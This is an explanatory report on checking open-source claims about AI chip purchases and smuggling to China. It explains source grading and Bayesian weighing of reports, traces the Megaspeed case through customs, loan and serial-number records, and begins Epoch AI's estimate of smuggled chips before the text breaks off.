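# Verifying reported AI chip purchases, training-run sizes and military AI transfers from open sources

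## What these reports claim and how evidence is graded

Open-source verification means checking a claim against evidence that anyone can obtain, such as company filings, trade records, satellite images, published research and photographs of wreckage. Journalists, research groups and governments have used it to check claims about artificial intelligence, typically that a company has obtained chips the law bars it from having, that a developer has trained a very large model, or that a firm has supplied an army with AI. Many of these are single-source reports, which rely on one person, document or dataset even when many outlets repeat the story.

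The chips in these reports are nearly always graphics processing units, or GPUs, from the American company Nvidia. Engineers designed GPUs to draw three-dimensional scenes in video games, and AI developers adopted them because they can process enormous volumes of data, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, describes a lead in the most powerful chips as a geopolitical advantage that states want to keep. Fortune (2025) reported on a US indictment in which prosecutors alleged that China's armed forces wanted Nvidia GPUs for designing and testing weapons, including weapons of mass destruction.

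An export control is a law that forbids a seller to send certain goods abroad without a government licence. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed one on advanced chips in October 2022 to restrict China's ability to develop advanced AI models, according to Covington's *Unpacking the BIS Guidance on Chinese AI Chip Use* (2025). Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* (2025) notes that the rules also cover re-export from one foreign country to another. According to Epoch AI, Commerce tightened the rules in October 2023, and in April 2025 it extended the licence requirement to the H20, a chip that Nvidia had developed to comply with the earlier limits. BIS told Quartz (2026) that a sale to a subsidiary of a Chinese-headquartered firm has needed a licence since 2023, even if the subsidiary is outside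 China, for example in Malaysia. Renting differs from buying because a customer in Shenzhen can remotely use GPUs that are lawfully in a Malaysian data centre.

A training run is the long computation in which a developer adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, to fit a body of data. Its size is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) that the chips perform. Published figures often cover only the final run. Gregory Allen told a US House committee that the figure from the Chinese developer DeepSeek left out the hundreds of experiments that came before that run. Regulators care about size because it roughly indicates what a model may be able to do, and some laws attach duties to models above a set number of FLOP.

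### One report, six claims

On 22 October 2026 Lava, an Israeli security firm, announced that it had found 32 Nvidia B300 chips on internet addresses in China. The B300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which nobody may ship to China without a US licence. Lava identified the chips remotely. Operators of GPU servers run a monitoring program called DCGM Exporter, which publishes each chip's model, unique identifier, temperature and load on a web page. According to Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026), Lava found more than 2,000 servers whose operators had left that page open to the internet.

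The published story makes six claims: that the chips exist, how many there are, who holds them, where they are, what the holder uses them for, and whether somebody broke a law. Lava's data are much more relevant to some of these claims than to others.

The data are good evidence that the chips exist, because the program takes the model name from the chip itself and an operator has little reason to fake a page meant for its own engineers. The count of 32 is a sound minimum, since each chip has its own identifier, but it includes only chips on carelessly configured servers and can't be used to estimate the rest. Lava's larger counts need more care. Help Net Security reported 1,967 exposed GPUs in China. Two weeks later, The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) reported 4,724, although both gave the worldwide sample as "more than 12,000". Neither writer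 explains the jump.

Who holds the chips is much less clear. *Nvidia's Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network*, a briefing by Liu in The Information, names the carrier as China Telecom, which is state-owned. Lava's own post does not name the carrier. An internet address identifies the network a server uses to connect to the internet, but the server may belong to any of the carrier's customers. Lava also found 71 exposed hosts of the same kind at the cloud company Voltage Park, which confirmed that its customers had set up all of them.

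The evidence of location is no firmer. Lava warned that matching an address to a country "is not definitive", because a proxy or tunnel can route traffic through China while the hardware is elsewhere. The readings also show whether a chip is busy, but not what job it is running. Nearly 60% of the GPUs in Lava's worldwide sample were idle when observed. Other evidence can bear on use but not location. Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* reports that the research group Unemployment Labs found numerical traces of Blackwell hardware in the published weights of Chinese models. These traces are evidence of which chips trained the models, but they don't show where those chips were.

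Lava also stated that its finding does not establish an export-control violation. Showing one would require knowing who sold the chips, when and by what route, and whether a licence existed.

Uncertainty also compounds across the claims. If each of the six is 90% likely once the ones before it hold, all six together are only about 53% likely (0.9^6). Reports about a model or a weapon can be split into separate claims in the same way. For instance, a contract between an army and a cloud company is good evidence of a sale but poor evidence of what the soldiers ran on the service.

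### Grading the source and grading the information

Intelligence services have long judged the messenger and the message apart. The Admiralty code, now NATO's grading system, pairs a letter for the reliability of the source with a number for the credibility of the particular item. MISP's *Admiralty Scale* (2018), part of a library of labels for security analysts, lists them all:

| Reliability of the source | Credibility of the information |
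|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

According to Pangea Research's *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System*, a report tagged B2 comes from a source with a strong record and fits other reporting, but nobody has independently confirmed it. Graders must consider the letter and the number independently, according to the text of the rules that Valentina Dragos submitted to a working group on uncertainty. Even a good source can pass on a false rumour, and a habitual liar is sometimes right. An item that flatly contradicts earlier reports gets a 5. A 6 means that the item is new and there is nothing to compare it to, so the grade doesn't count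 against it.

Nvidia confirmed a flaw that Lava had reported in the same monitoring software, rated it 8.2 out of 10 for severity and issued a fix. But finding software flaws is different from tracing hardware, so a cautious grader might give Lava a C. The number has to vary by claim, because a single grade for the whole story would be misleading. A 2 seems fair for the existence of the chips, a 3 for the claim that China Telecom itself holds them, and a 6 for the claim that the law was broken.

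An older British scheme, set out in HMRC's *The National Intelligence Model (5x5x5)*, has a separate mark for information the source knows personally rather than second-hand. This distinction matters for unnamed officials, such as the one whose statement about DeepSeek's chips is discussed below, because readers cannot tell where the official got the information.

### When a second report adds something

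Corroboration is evidence that originates independently of the first source and supports the same part of the claim. On 10 November 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg story about the Chinese developer Moonshot AI's deal to rent 32 servers with B300 chips. The story doesn't confirm Lava's figure of 32, because 32 servers with eight chips each hold 256 chips. The deal is also evidence about a tenant, while Lava's evidence was about internet addresses.

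The likelihood ratio puts a number on what a report is worth. It is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if the claim is false. Suppose that a newspaper would report a certain chip purchase 40% of the time if the purchase had happened, and 10% of the time if it had not. The ratio is 4. Bayes' rule then takes a simple form:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

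A reader who starts at a probability of 20% holds odds of 1 to 4. A report with a likelihood ratio of 4 brings the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%, and a second, independent report of the same strength brings them to 4 to 1, or 80%. If the second report instead rests on the same source as the first, then once the first has appeared, the second would follow whether the claim was true or false, so its ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 50%. Many real cases fall in between. For example, a reporter may call a new contact who heard the story partly from the first report's source. If that call has a ratio of 1.5, it raises the probability from 50% to 60%.

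In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek had used smuggled Blackwell chips. Bloomberg Government's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relays that report, as its headline shows, so it is not independent evidence. The Information had six unnamed sources, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries far-fetched reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*. If those six were independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, they would raise a prior of 20% to 99.9%. If all six were repeating one colleague, the probability would rise only to 50%. Outsiders cannot tell which is the case because the reporters have promised not to name their sources.

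Reporters can lower the risk of error by using different kinds of records, since one person's mistake seldom gets into all of them. For a 2025 story on the chip black market, the Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and people directly involved in the deals, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips* (2025).

Circular reporting, in which several seemingly independent reports trace back to one source, also tends to drop caveats. Lava had declined to allege any violation. Within a day or so, Tom's Hardware ran the story as *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, and the Russian site iXBT then published *Контрабанда пробила запреты США* (2026), which translates as "Smuggling has broken through the US bans". In its rebuttal, Nvidia's spokesperson had told Tom's Hardware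 that diversion, which means sending controlled goods to a buyer or place other than the permitted one, came to under half of one percent "in recent court cases". iXBT reported this as half a percent of the installed base, which is a different quantity.

### Curveball, and probability against confidence

The standard example of one source being mistaken for several is an Iraqi informant code-named Curveball, who described mobile plants for making biological weapons. In October 2002 the US agencies' joint National Intelligence Estimate changed its judgment from saying that Iraq could have such weapons to saying that it had them, and the change rested primarily on his account. Secretary of State Colin Powell then told the UN Security Council that Saddam Hussein had stockpiles of them. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, traces Powell's claim to CIA data that relied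 principally on information the agency had obtained indirectly from Curveball. An outsider could have counted the estimate, the CIA and Powell as three authorities, although all three relied mainly on Curveball, who had made up his account.

The Silberman-Robb Commission, which President George W. Bush set up to examine the failure, delivered its *Report to the President of the United States* on 31 March 2005. The commission called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all of their pre-war judgments on Iraq's weapons, as the Arms Control Association reported. It found that the Defense Department's human-intelligence service had not even tried to validate Curveball's reporting, and that analysts had discounted early signs of trouble. John McLaughlin, then the CIA's deputy director, said afterwards that he had not known before Powell's speech that a likely fabricator was behind the passage. He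 also said that he and Powell's staff had spent much of the preparation removing material they judged unreliable. They caught other claims but missed this one, because reading a draft closely does little to expose a bad source.

The 2002 estimate had another fault, which the National Intelligence University has examined: its drafters expressed levels of confidence without explaining them. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring proper expression of uncertainty, and the intelligence agencies turned that into a directive, ICD 203, in 2007. Its later text, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, has seven bands for the probability of an event:

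| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| almost no chance | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | 5–20% |
| unlikely | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| likely | 55–80% |
| very likely | 80–95% |
| almost certain | 95–99% |

Confidence is a separate judgment about how much source material there is for the estimate, how good it is, and how far the conclusion depends on assumptions. Analysts are not allowed to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. Two estimates can have the same likelihood but different confidence. The chance that a fair coin lands heads is 50%, and everyone can be highly confident of that figure. In the worked example above, the chance that the company bought the chips is also 50% after one article, but confidence in it should be low because a single authentic invoice would overturn it.

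The distinction has not always been clear in practice. Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print* includes an older critique arguing that the agencies' meaning of confidence was unclear because they described it one way and used it another. The complaint has some force, since nobody can check a confidence level against events as they can a probability. But a confidence level is still a useful warning of how much a number may change.

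### Denials, refusals and silence

The weight of an accused company's response depends on how much more likely the company would be to give it if the claim were false. Most general denials are weak evidence by this standard. Nvidia called the DeepSeek smuggling claims "far-fetched" and unsubstantiated, and promised to pursue credible tips. TechRepublic's *Nvidia Calls DeepSeek Smuggling Claims ‘Far-Fetched’* reported this alongside a US prosecution over more than $160 million of smuggled Nvidia chips. The prosecution doesn't show that DeepSeek had any of those chips, but it does show that large-scale smuggling had taken place, so a seller's disbelief counts for little. If a company would issue such a denial 95% of the time when the claim is false and 90% of the time when it is true, a reader who thought the claim 50% likely should lower that to about 49%.

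A specific denial can be much stronger evidence than a general one, because others can check it and it badly hurts the company if it turns out to be false. Stan reported that Moonshot disputed the documents behind Bloomberg's story. Suppose a company would dispute genuine documents 20% of the time and false ones 60% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then one third, so a dispute lowers a 50% probability that the documents are genuine to 25%. These figures are illustrative, and the real ones depend on whether the company says what is wrong with the documents and whether anybody can test its answer.

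A "no comment" is usually not evidence either way. Bloomberg's reporters traced a Blackwell server rack in Shanghai to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte by its serial number and asked who had bought it, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Gigabyte declined to answer, citing company policy, and added that it complies with the law. A company with such a policy would decline whether or not the sale was legal, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The same reasoning applies to DeepSeek, which did not respond when The Information asked about its chips.

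Statements against a company's own interest deserve the most weight. Business Today's *Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility* reports that the computer maker Dell confirmed it had cut off Aperia, a Singapore cloud company, in February 2025 over concerns about diversion. Aperia denies wrongdoing, and Dell's concerns don't prove that diversion occurred, but Dell had no obvious reason to invent them about its own customer.

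Three months after that cut-off, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". A lack of evidence counts against a claim only if somebody has looked where the evidence would appear. Inside China, that condition is mostly not met. In *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) judged it nearly impossible to verify a chip's end user (whoever finally uses it) once it has crossed the border, because its holder can redirect it or let others use it without the exporter's knowledge.

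## Megaspeed: tracing Nvidia chips through trade records, company registers and serial numbers

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company founded by Alice Huang in 2023, buys servers containing Nvidia chips, places them in data centres, mostly in Malaysia, and rents out the computing power. It soon became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. The US government is investigating whether some of its chips went on to China, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The company drew wide attention only in autumn 2026, after reports of a personal relationship between Alice Huang and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. By then reporters had been working on the trade records for a year.

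### The import records

The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* gave the first detailed account in October 2025. Using data from ImportGenius, a company that sells trade records, it reported that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, a Singapore start-up, had quickly bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia's most advanced products. Most came from the American branch of a Chinese company that Washington had already sanctioned for supplying technology to China's military. That was a surprising supplier for a start-up, but Malaysian data centres could lawfully import such chips.

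In December 2025 Bloomberg reported a larger total of at least 136,000 GPUs, worth $4.6 billion, that Megaspeed had imported between its launch and November 2025, according to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025). More than half were Blackwells. Bloomberg took the figure from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records compiled by a vendor called Big Trade Data. The average of about $33,800 per chip is believable, so a gross error in the units is unlikely. An importer also has little reason to declare billions of dollars' worth of chips that never arrived. The records are therefore good evidence that the chips reached Southeast Asia, but they don't show where the chips went next.

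C4ADS repeated the $4.6 billion figure in September 2026, citing Bloomberg and The New York Times for Megaspeed's position as the region's largest importer. Its report is not an independent measurement of the imports.

### Why a gap of 50,000 chips is a lead

Bloomberg compared the imports with two sets of figures from Nvidia. Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand Blackwells when they visited Megaspeed's data centres, according to inventory details that US officials received. Nvidia also gave the officials a count of the chips its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed, which was 50,000 short, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026), a summary of a Bloomberg story of 9 November 2026. If Bloomberg measured the shortfall against its total of 136,000, Nvidia had accounted for about 86,000 chips.

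Diversion would explain the gap, but so would several ordinary things.

| Innocent explanation | Why it is plausible | What would rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| The chips were in storage | Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when a US permit system for the region was due to start, so chips may have arrived before there was room for them | A full count in the warehouses |
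| Nvidia's count was incomplete | Server makers sell most of the hardware and may have recorded a subsidiary or middleman as the buyer | Sales ledgers from every server maker |
| Customs data counted some chips twice | A server that goes abroad for repair, or moves from Malaysia to Indonesia, can produce two import entries | Serial numbers matched across entries |
| The two counts used different units | An entry may list chips, trays or whole servers | Invoices for a sample of shipments |
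| Megaspeed moved or resold chips lawfully | A buyer in another unrestricted country may have taken them | Resale contracts and export entries |

Storage is the best-supported explanation for the missing hardware. An Nvidia official told Bloomberg that the company had inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but would not say whether the stored quantities matched the missing ones. Nvidia also weakened its wording. In mid-November 2025 it said that the GPUs were "where they are supposed to be", and a month later it said it had identified "substantially" all of them.

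Other facts make the inspections harder to rely on. Nvidia told Washington that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them told Bloomberg that they had no Megaspeed hardware. There might be an innocent explanation, such as equipment held under another tenant's name, but Nvidia declined to comment. Inspection counts also go out of date. Megaspeed's largest landlord, the data-centre company BDC, told lenders in February 2026 that another tenant had taken over all 68.4 megawatts earmarked for Megaspeed, so any servers in that space had to move, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026).

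Suppose, for illustration, that a firm diverting chips would show a gap this large 90% of the time, and that an honest firm growing this quickly would show one 25% of the time. The gap alone would then have a likelihood ratio of 3.6, raising a 20% prior probability of diversion to about 47%. That would justify an inspection, but it would fall far short of proving a crime. Bloomberg itself reported no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China in December 2025, according to the Thai newspaper Thairath.

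### The official timeline

On 17 November 2026 the US Commerce and Justice departments issued a joint statement on the case. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* and MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* give the same dates:

- In 2024 Commerce opened an investigation after its monitoring picked up suspicious activity.
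- In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. In the same month, agents from BIS and Singaporean officers carried out an on-site check at Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang.
- The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

The statement announced no charges against Megaspeed or Alice Huang, as Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* notes, and promised action against "any criminal conduct that may have occurred". It is strong evidence that the investigation is serious but only weak evidence of guilt, because prosecutors open many cases that never lead to a charge.

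Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025, five months after Nvidia's decision. The departments did not explain the timing. An Nvidia spokesman told The Wall Street Journal that the ban covered all sales and shipments and was still in force, and that Commerce had since allowed Nvidia to send parts and replacement components. Replacements can hardly account for $787 million of GPUs. According to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), a partisan article critical of Commerce, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, asked whether the ban extended to two Megaspeed subsidiaries, Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International.

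The goods in the customs records may have come from a supplier other than Nvidia. Internal Megaspeed records reviewed by Reuters include an $804 million order for GB300 hardware involving a supplier linked to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the US has blacklisted, according to *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its 'policy is to comply'* (Stanciuc, 2026). The amount is close to the customs value, so the two records may describe the same goods, but nobody has shown that they do. If they do, Nvidia could have stopped selling to Megaspeed while a server maker kept supplying it.

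### A serial number in Shanghai

The gap in Malaysia could show only that chips were missing. In November 2026 Bloomberg instead looked for restricted chips in China and tried to trace them back.

Bloomberg focused on the Yangtze River Delta Project, a Shanghai data centre that local media say is designed for up to 800,000 servers. Its first report, on 13 November, covered firms there with servers from Nvidia's earlier Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. Engadget headlined its summary *Bloomberg details web of Chinese AI companies with smuggled NVIDIA chips* (Moon, 2026), although it was unclear whether the shipments to one of those firms had US approval. The second report, two weeks later, covered Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, and The Straits Times ran it in full.

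Bloomberg started with a loan of 96 million yuan, about $14 million, from Shanghai Innovation Bank to a company called Shanghai Shuoyao, which had pledged hardware at the site as security. The bank's November filings gave a serial number. The filings establish that the company told its bank it owned a particular machine. The bank had a reason to check because its money was at risk, but a dishonest borrower could have copied a genuine number from a machine somewhere else.

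Reporters then entered the number in a public warranty database, which returned a manufacturer, Gigabyte, and a model name. A mistyped or invented number would be unlikely to match a real product, but the match doesn't show where the machine is.

The model name matched Gigabyte's GB300 NVL72, a rack about two metres tall that can weigh more than 1,500 kg. Manufacturers publish their model names, so a match can be checked. Gigabyte's catalogue lists the rack's compute trays under the code XN15-CB0-LA01, with 18 trays to a rack. At four GPUs per tray, that gives the 72 in the product's name. This match is the strongest part of the trace, and because the licence rule covers every Blackwell chip, a mistake about the exact configuration would not change whether the rule applies.

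The size of the loan is harder to explain. At about $44,900 per GB300 chip, the price in Megaspeed's import records, a rack of 72 would cost about $3.2 million, less than a quarter of the loan. Shuoyao may have pledged other equipment too, or paid far more than the Malaysian price.

Another firm at the site, Shanghai Kezhan, described a GB200 server, also a Blackwell product, in papers for a 90 million yuan loan from a leasing company owned by a local government agency. It also disclosed 32 H200 servers without giving their serial numbers, which makes them much harder to trace. Big Trade Data's records show that in May 2025 Kezhan received an $11 million air shipment from Malaysia. The customs form listed the goods as "storage chassis", the casing of a storage server, but the tariff code was for computing servers. The unit price was $264,108, far too much for a casing and within the range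 for Hopper servers.

The total implies about 42 machines. At eight GPUs each, the price is about $33,000 per GPU, close to the average in Megaspeed's import records. A wrong description could be an honest mistake, and no inspector has reported opening the boxes. But the code and the price both fit servers and contradict the description, so the boxes more likely held servers. This is evidence of a shipment from Malaysia to Shanghai, but it doesn't concern the GB300 rack, which belonged to a different company.

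Nobody outside the trade knows how the rack reached Shanghai or who sold it to Shuoyao. Gigabyte should know the rack's first buyer but declined to tell Bloomberg who it was. The documents cover only hardware pledged for loans, so they give a minimum but can't be used to estimate the total.

Megaspeed's own part is also unproven. It used a rendering of the Shanghai project in a 2024 investor presentation, which said its largest computing cluster was in an unnamed "specific area". In November 2026, Shuoyao confirmed that it was one of Megaspeed's service providers and described the relationship as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". These facts connect Megaspeed to the site and one of its occupants, but Bloomberg said it had no evidence that Megaspeed itself had diverted hardware there. The hardware could also have come from other suppliers. Bloomberg traced Dell servers in Chinese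 filings to a purchase by Aperia, the Singapore firm that Dell had cut off, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese Filings Link Nvidia Partner’s Dell Servers to Shanghai AI Firm* (2026).

### Three news organisations, one kind of record

Two other news organisations searched Chinese financing records in the same weeks. Reuters went through dozens of filings in a central-bank credit registry and found up to 764 AI servers and modules, declared to be worth $270 million, that had been pledged or leased by companies linked to Alice Huang's family and associates. Century Litong, a server-rental company, accounts for up to 512 servers in five leasing deals between May and December 2024. Wuhu Century Longteng, a data-centre operator, accounts for the 252 modules, which it pledged in April 2026. Business Standard carries the story as *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 million in AI servers in China*.

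Reuters cautioned that the records don't establish that the servers contained prohibited chips, or how and when they entered China. One entry lists 128 servers with eight graphics processors each and a combined speed of "989 PFLOPs", or 989 quadrillion operations a second. That is about 0.97 quadrillion for each of the 1,024 chips, close to the H100's rated 0.99 at 16-bit precision. The H200 and H800 have the same rating, so the speed suggests Hopper-generation chips but can't identify the model.

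The New York Times got further because its documents included serial numbers. Reporters checked these against records on the websites of Gigabyte and Super Micro, an American server maker, and identified nearly 400 machines with restricted processors, according to The Straits Times' *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026). Most held H100 or H200 chips, and 28 held Blackwells. Nvidia's name does not appear in the documents, so the identification depends on the manufacturers' records.

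Those records also show that warranties on most of the H100 and H200 servers began between March 2024 and August 2025, according to DNA India's *Nvidia Chip Scandal*. The servers had therefore left the factory before Washington decided, in December 2025, to let H200s go to China. They may have spent time in a third country, however, and their arrival dates are unknown. Timing makes no difference for the 28 Blackwell servers. Jiangsu Lettall Electronic, Century Litong's parent, bought those for nearly $15 million from a Chinese supplier, and nobody has established where the supplier got them.

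All three stories start from what Chinese borrowers told their lenders, so they don't independently confirm one another, and their numbers can't be reliably added together. Wuhu Century Longteng appears in both the Reuters and the New York Times reports, so adding 764 to 400 would probably count some machines twice. Even Reuters' own total may include repeats, because one server can secure more than one financing arrangement. The independent evidence comes from the manufacturers' serial-number records, which the borrowers do not control. It is good evidence of the chips' existence and type, and of who claimed to hold them, but it doesn't show whether Megaspeed supplied any.

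### Ownership

Megaspeed's ownership matters even if none of its chips reached China, because the US also requires a licence for chip sales to foreign subsidiaries of firms headquartered there. US officials are examining whether Megaspeed, which is registered in Singapore, is in practice a Chinese company. If it is, purchases that looked lawful could have been violations from the start.

Nvidia told Bloomberg in December 2025 that Megaspeed was owned and operated entirely outside China and had no Chinese shareholders. Company registers show a more complicated history. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* describes how Megaspeed began as the overseas unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming firm with state investors, then separated from it in 2023 and took its present name. Nvidia's statement could be true of the shareholders after the split even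 if there were Chinese control by other means. C4ADS examined corporate data and concluded that Megaspeed has a web of ultimate beneficial owners (the people who finally profit from a company) who "may have ties" to China, which is not a finding that China controls the company.

The registers are clearer about the firms in China. Bloomberg looked up Shanghai Kezhan on Qizhidao, a company-information service, and found that 7Road had acquired 16.7% of it in February 2024, through a company 7Road had bought from Alice Huang in 2019. The other 83.3% belongs to NeXPower Japan, which the Chinese business outlet Caixin says Alice Huang controls. Bloomberg visited NeXPower's registered address in Tokyo, but staff there would not confirm that it was the company's office. Kang Wei, whom Reuters identifies as Alice Huang's husband, is president of the Yangtze River Delta Project and chaired Wuhu Century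 Longteng until 2024. Alice Huang's sister, Huang Yu, held a majority of Wuhu Century Longteng through investment vehicles until early 2026.

Together, these records show that the same small group of people had interests in a large buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia and in firms that held restricted chips in China. This gives the group a motive and an opportunity to move chips between them, but relatives and former partners can run separate businesses. Only a shipping record or an invoice would show that goods moved from the buyer to the firms in China.

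### A lawful use for the chips

Megaspeed's contracts offer clues to what it did with many of its chips. On 1 December 2026 Reuters reported on 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, totaling about $13.3 billion. The total overstates the business because it includes deposits, amendments and overlapping deals. It also includes deals within the group, such as about $300 million in agreements between Megaspeed's Singapore and Malaysian subsidiaries, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026).

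The largest customer in the records is Apex Enterprise Solutions, the Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Two entries from March 2025 record deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 computing modules and $1.52 billion for 440 Blackwell systems. Both deposits come to about $3.45 million per unit, roughly the price of a 72-chip rack. If the units were such racks and the two entries don't overlap, the racks would hold about 76,000 GPUs, more than half of everything Megaspeed imported. Apex would rent these chips abroad rather than take delivery.

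US controls largely did not cover this kind of renting until 16 November 2026, when BIS announced licence requirements for chips going to large overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies. The contracts therefore support an innocent explanation of where the Blackwells went. But Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand at the sites, which is hard to reconcile with the contracts unless most of the racks were still in storage. Reuters said that the documents do not show hardware reaching China, and it could not establish which deals went through. The documents are evidence of orders, and checking them would still require counting the machines.

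### What the companies replied

In December 2025, Megaspeed said that Bloomberg's report contained "misleading information and incorrect insinuations". According to NDTV Profit's *Megaspeed Responds As Illegal Operations Allegations Surface Over Ex-Executive's Nvidia Ties*, Megaspeed also said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected it over the previous six months and found no evidence of illegal transfers. The company did not rule out suing Bloomberg, and it posted the statement again on 9 November 2026.

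Three days later its chief executive, James Tan Yong Pong, said that Megaspeed took export controls "extremely seriously", had cooperated with BIS inspections and was ready to cooperate with any other US authority. He said it had hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs and independently verify its compliance, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*. In a further statement Megaspeed said that press claims about its operations lacked verifiable evidence and that outside counsel would conduct an internal investigation, as Mediafax's *Compania Megaspeed, aflată în centrul scandalului Nvidia* reported. It says that Alice Huang left in August 2025.

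The claim about inspections is weaker than it sounds. The joint statement mentions only one BIS check, which took place with Singaporean officers, whereas most of the servers were in Malaysia. The Justice Department later took over a criminal inquiry. Malaysia's trade ministry, however, said in 2025 that it had so far seen no clear evidence of violations. Singapore is separately investigating suspected breaches of its domestic law.

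Nvidia said in November 2026 that the diversion claims had been "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year", according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Its own ban on Megaspeed was still in force and the criminal investigation was ongoing, though the ban could be a precaution and so does not strictly contradict Nvidia's statement. Jensen Huang more cautiously told congressional investigators on 1 December that Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge", and that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to customers it believed would divert them, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *400 Restricted NVIDIA Servers Found at Firms Linked to Jensen Huang's Ex-Lover*. A spokesperson told Reuters that Nvidia's policy was to comply with export controls and that it was cooperating with congressional investigations,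 according to Head Topics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*. Nvidia did not answer Bloomberg's questions about the Shanghai site or respond to The New York Times. On 30 November it said that it would hire a chief compliance officer and require overseas buyers to run software that tracks the location of its chips.

Gigabyte told Bloomberg that it obeys the law and that every transaction must meet its internal requirements and the rules in force at the time. When The New York Times approached it days later, Gigabyte asked to see the records and said that it was looking into the matter. Super Micro said that it did not do business with the companies that The New York Times had linked to Alice Huang and her family. That denies a direct sale but does not rule out an indirect one, since such servers often pass through distributors.

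The manufacturers' sales records and Megaspeed's census could together settle much of this. If the serial numbers in the Shanghai filings matched machines sold to Megaspeed, that would nearly prove that its hardware reached China, but it would not show who sent it. If the census located all 136,000 chips by serial number and an outside auditor could check a sample, that would largely refute the diversion claim against Megaspeed. A total alone would settle little, because Megaspeed is paying for the count and a total cannot show whether the machines are the same ones it imported. As of early December 2026, neither Gigabyte nor Megaspeed had published any results.

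## How many smuggled AI chips have reached China

The Megaspeed records cover only one buyer, so a national total has to be estimated from the known cases and the amount of smuggling likely to remain hidden. The most detailed attempt is *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing. Epoch estimated that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, and considered it 90% likely that the true figure was between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

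The estimate is in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100 chips that would have the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's figures imply that a Blackwell B200 counts for about 2.5 H100e and an older A100 for about 0.3. The estimate covers only hardware that physically entered China, so it excludes, for example, chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia.

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways, since every smuggled chip has to leave the lawful supply chain and then reach a user in China. The diversion estimate starts from indictments and press investigations into chips that went missing outside China, and the resale estimate starts from the people who sell restricted chips inside the country. For both, Epoch AI ran Monte Carlo simulations, drawing random values for each uncertain input many times and recording the spread of the results. The median was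 about 530,000 H100e for the diversion estimate and about 700,000 for the resale estimate.

### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI listed twelve cases of diverted or missing chips from 2024 and 2025, totaling about 282,000 H100e. Servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro account for about 141,000 of these and the unexplained gap in Megaspeed's inventory for about 111,000, together 89% of the total.

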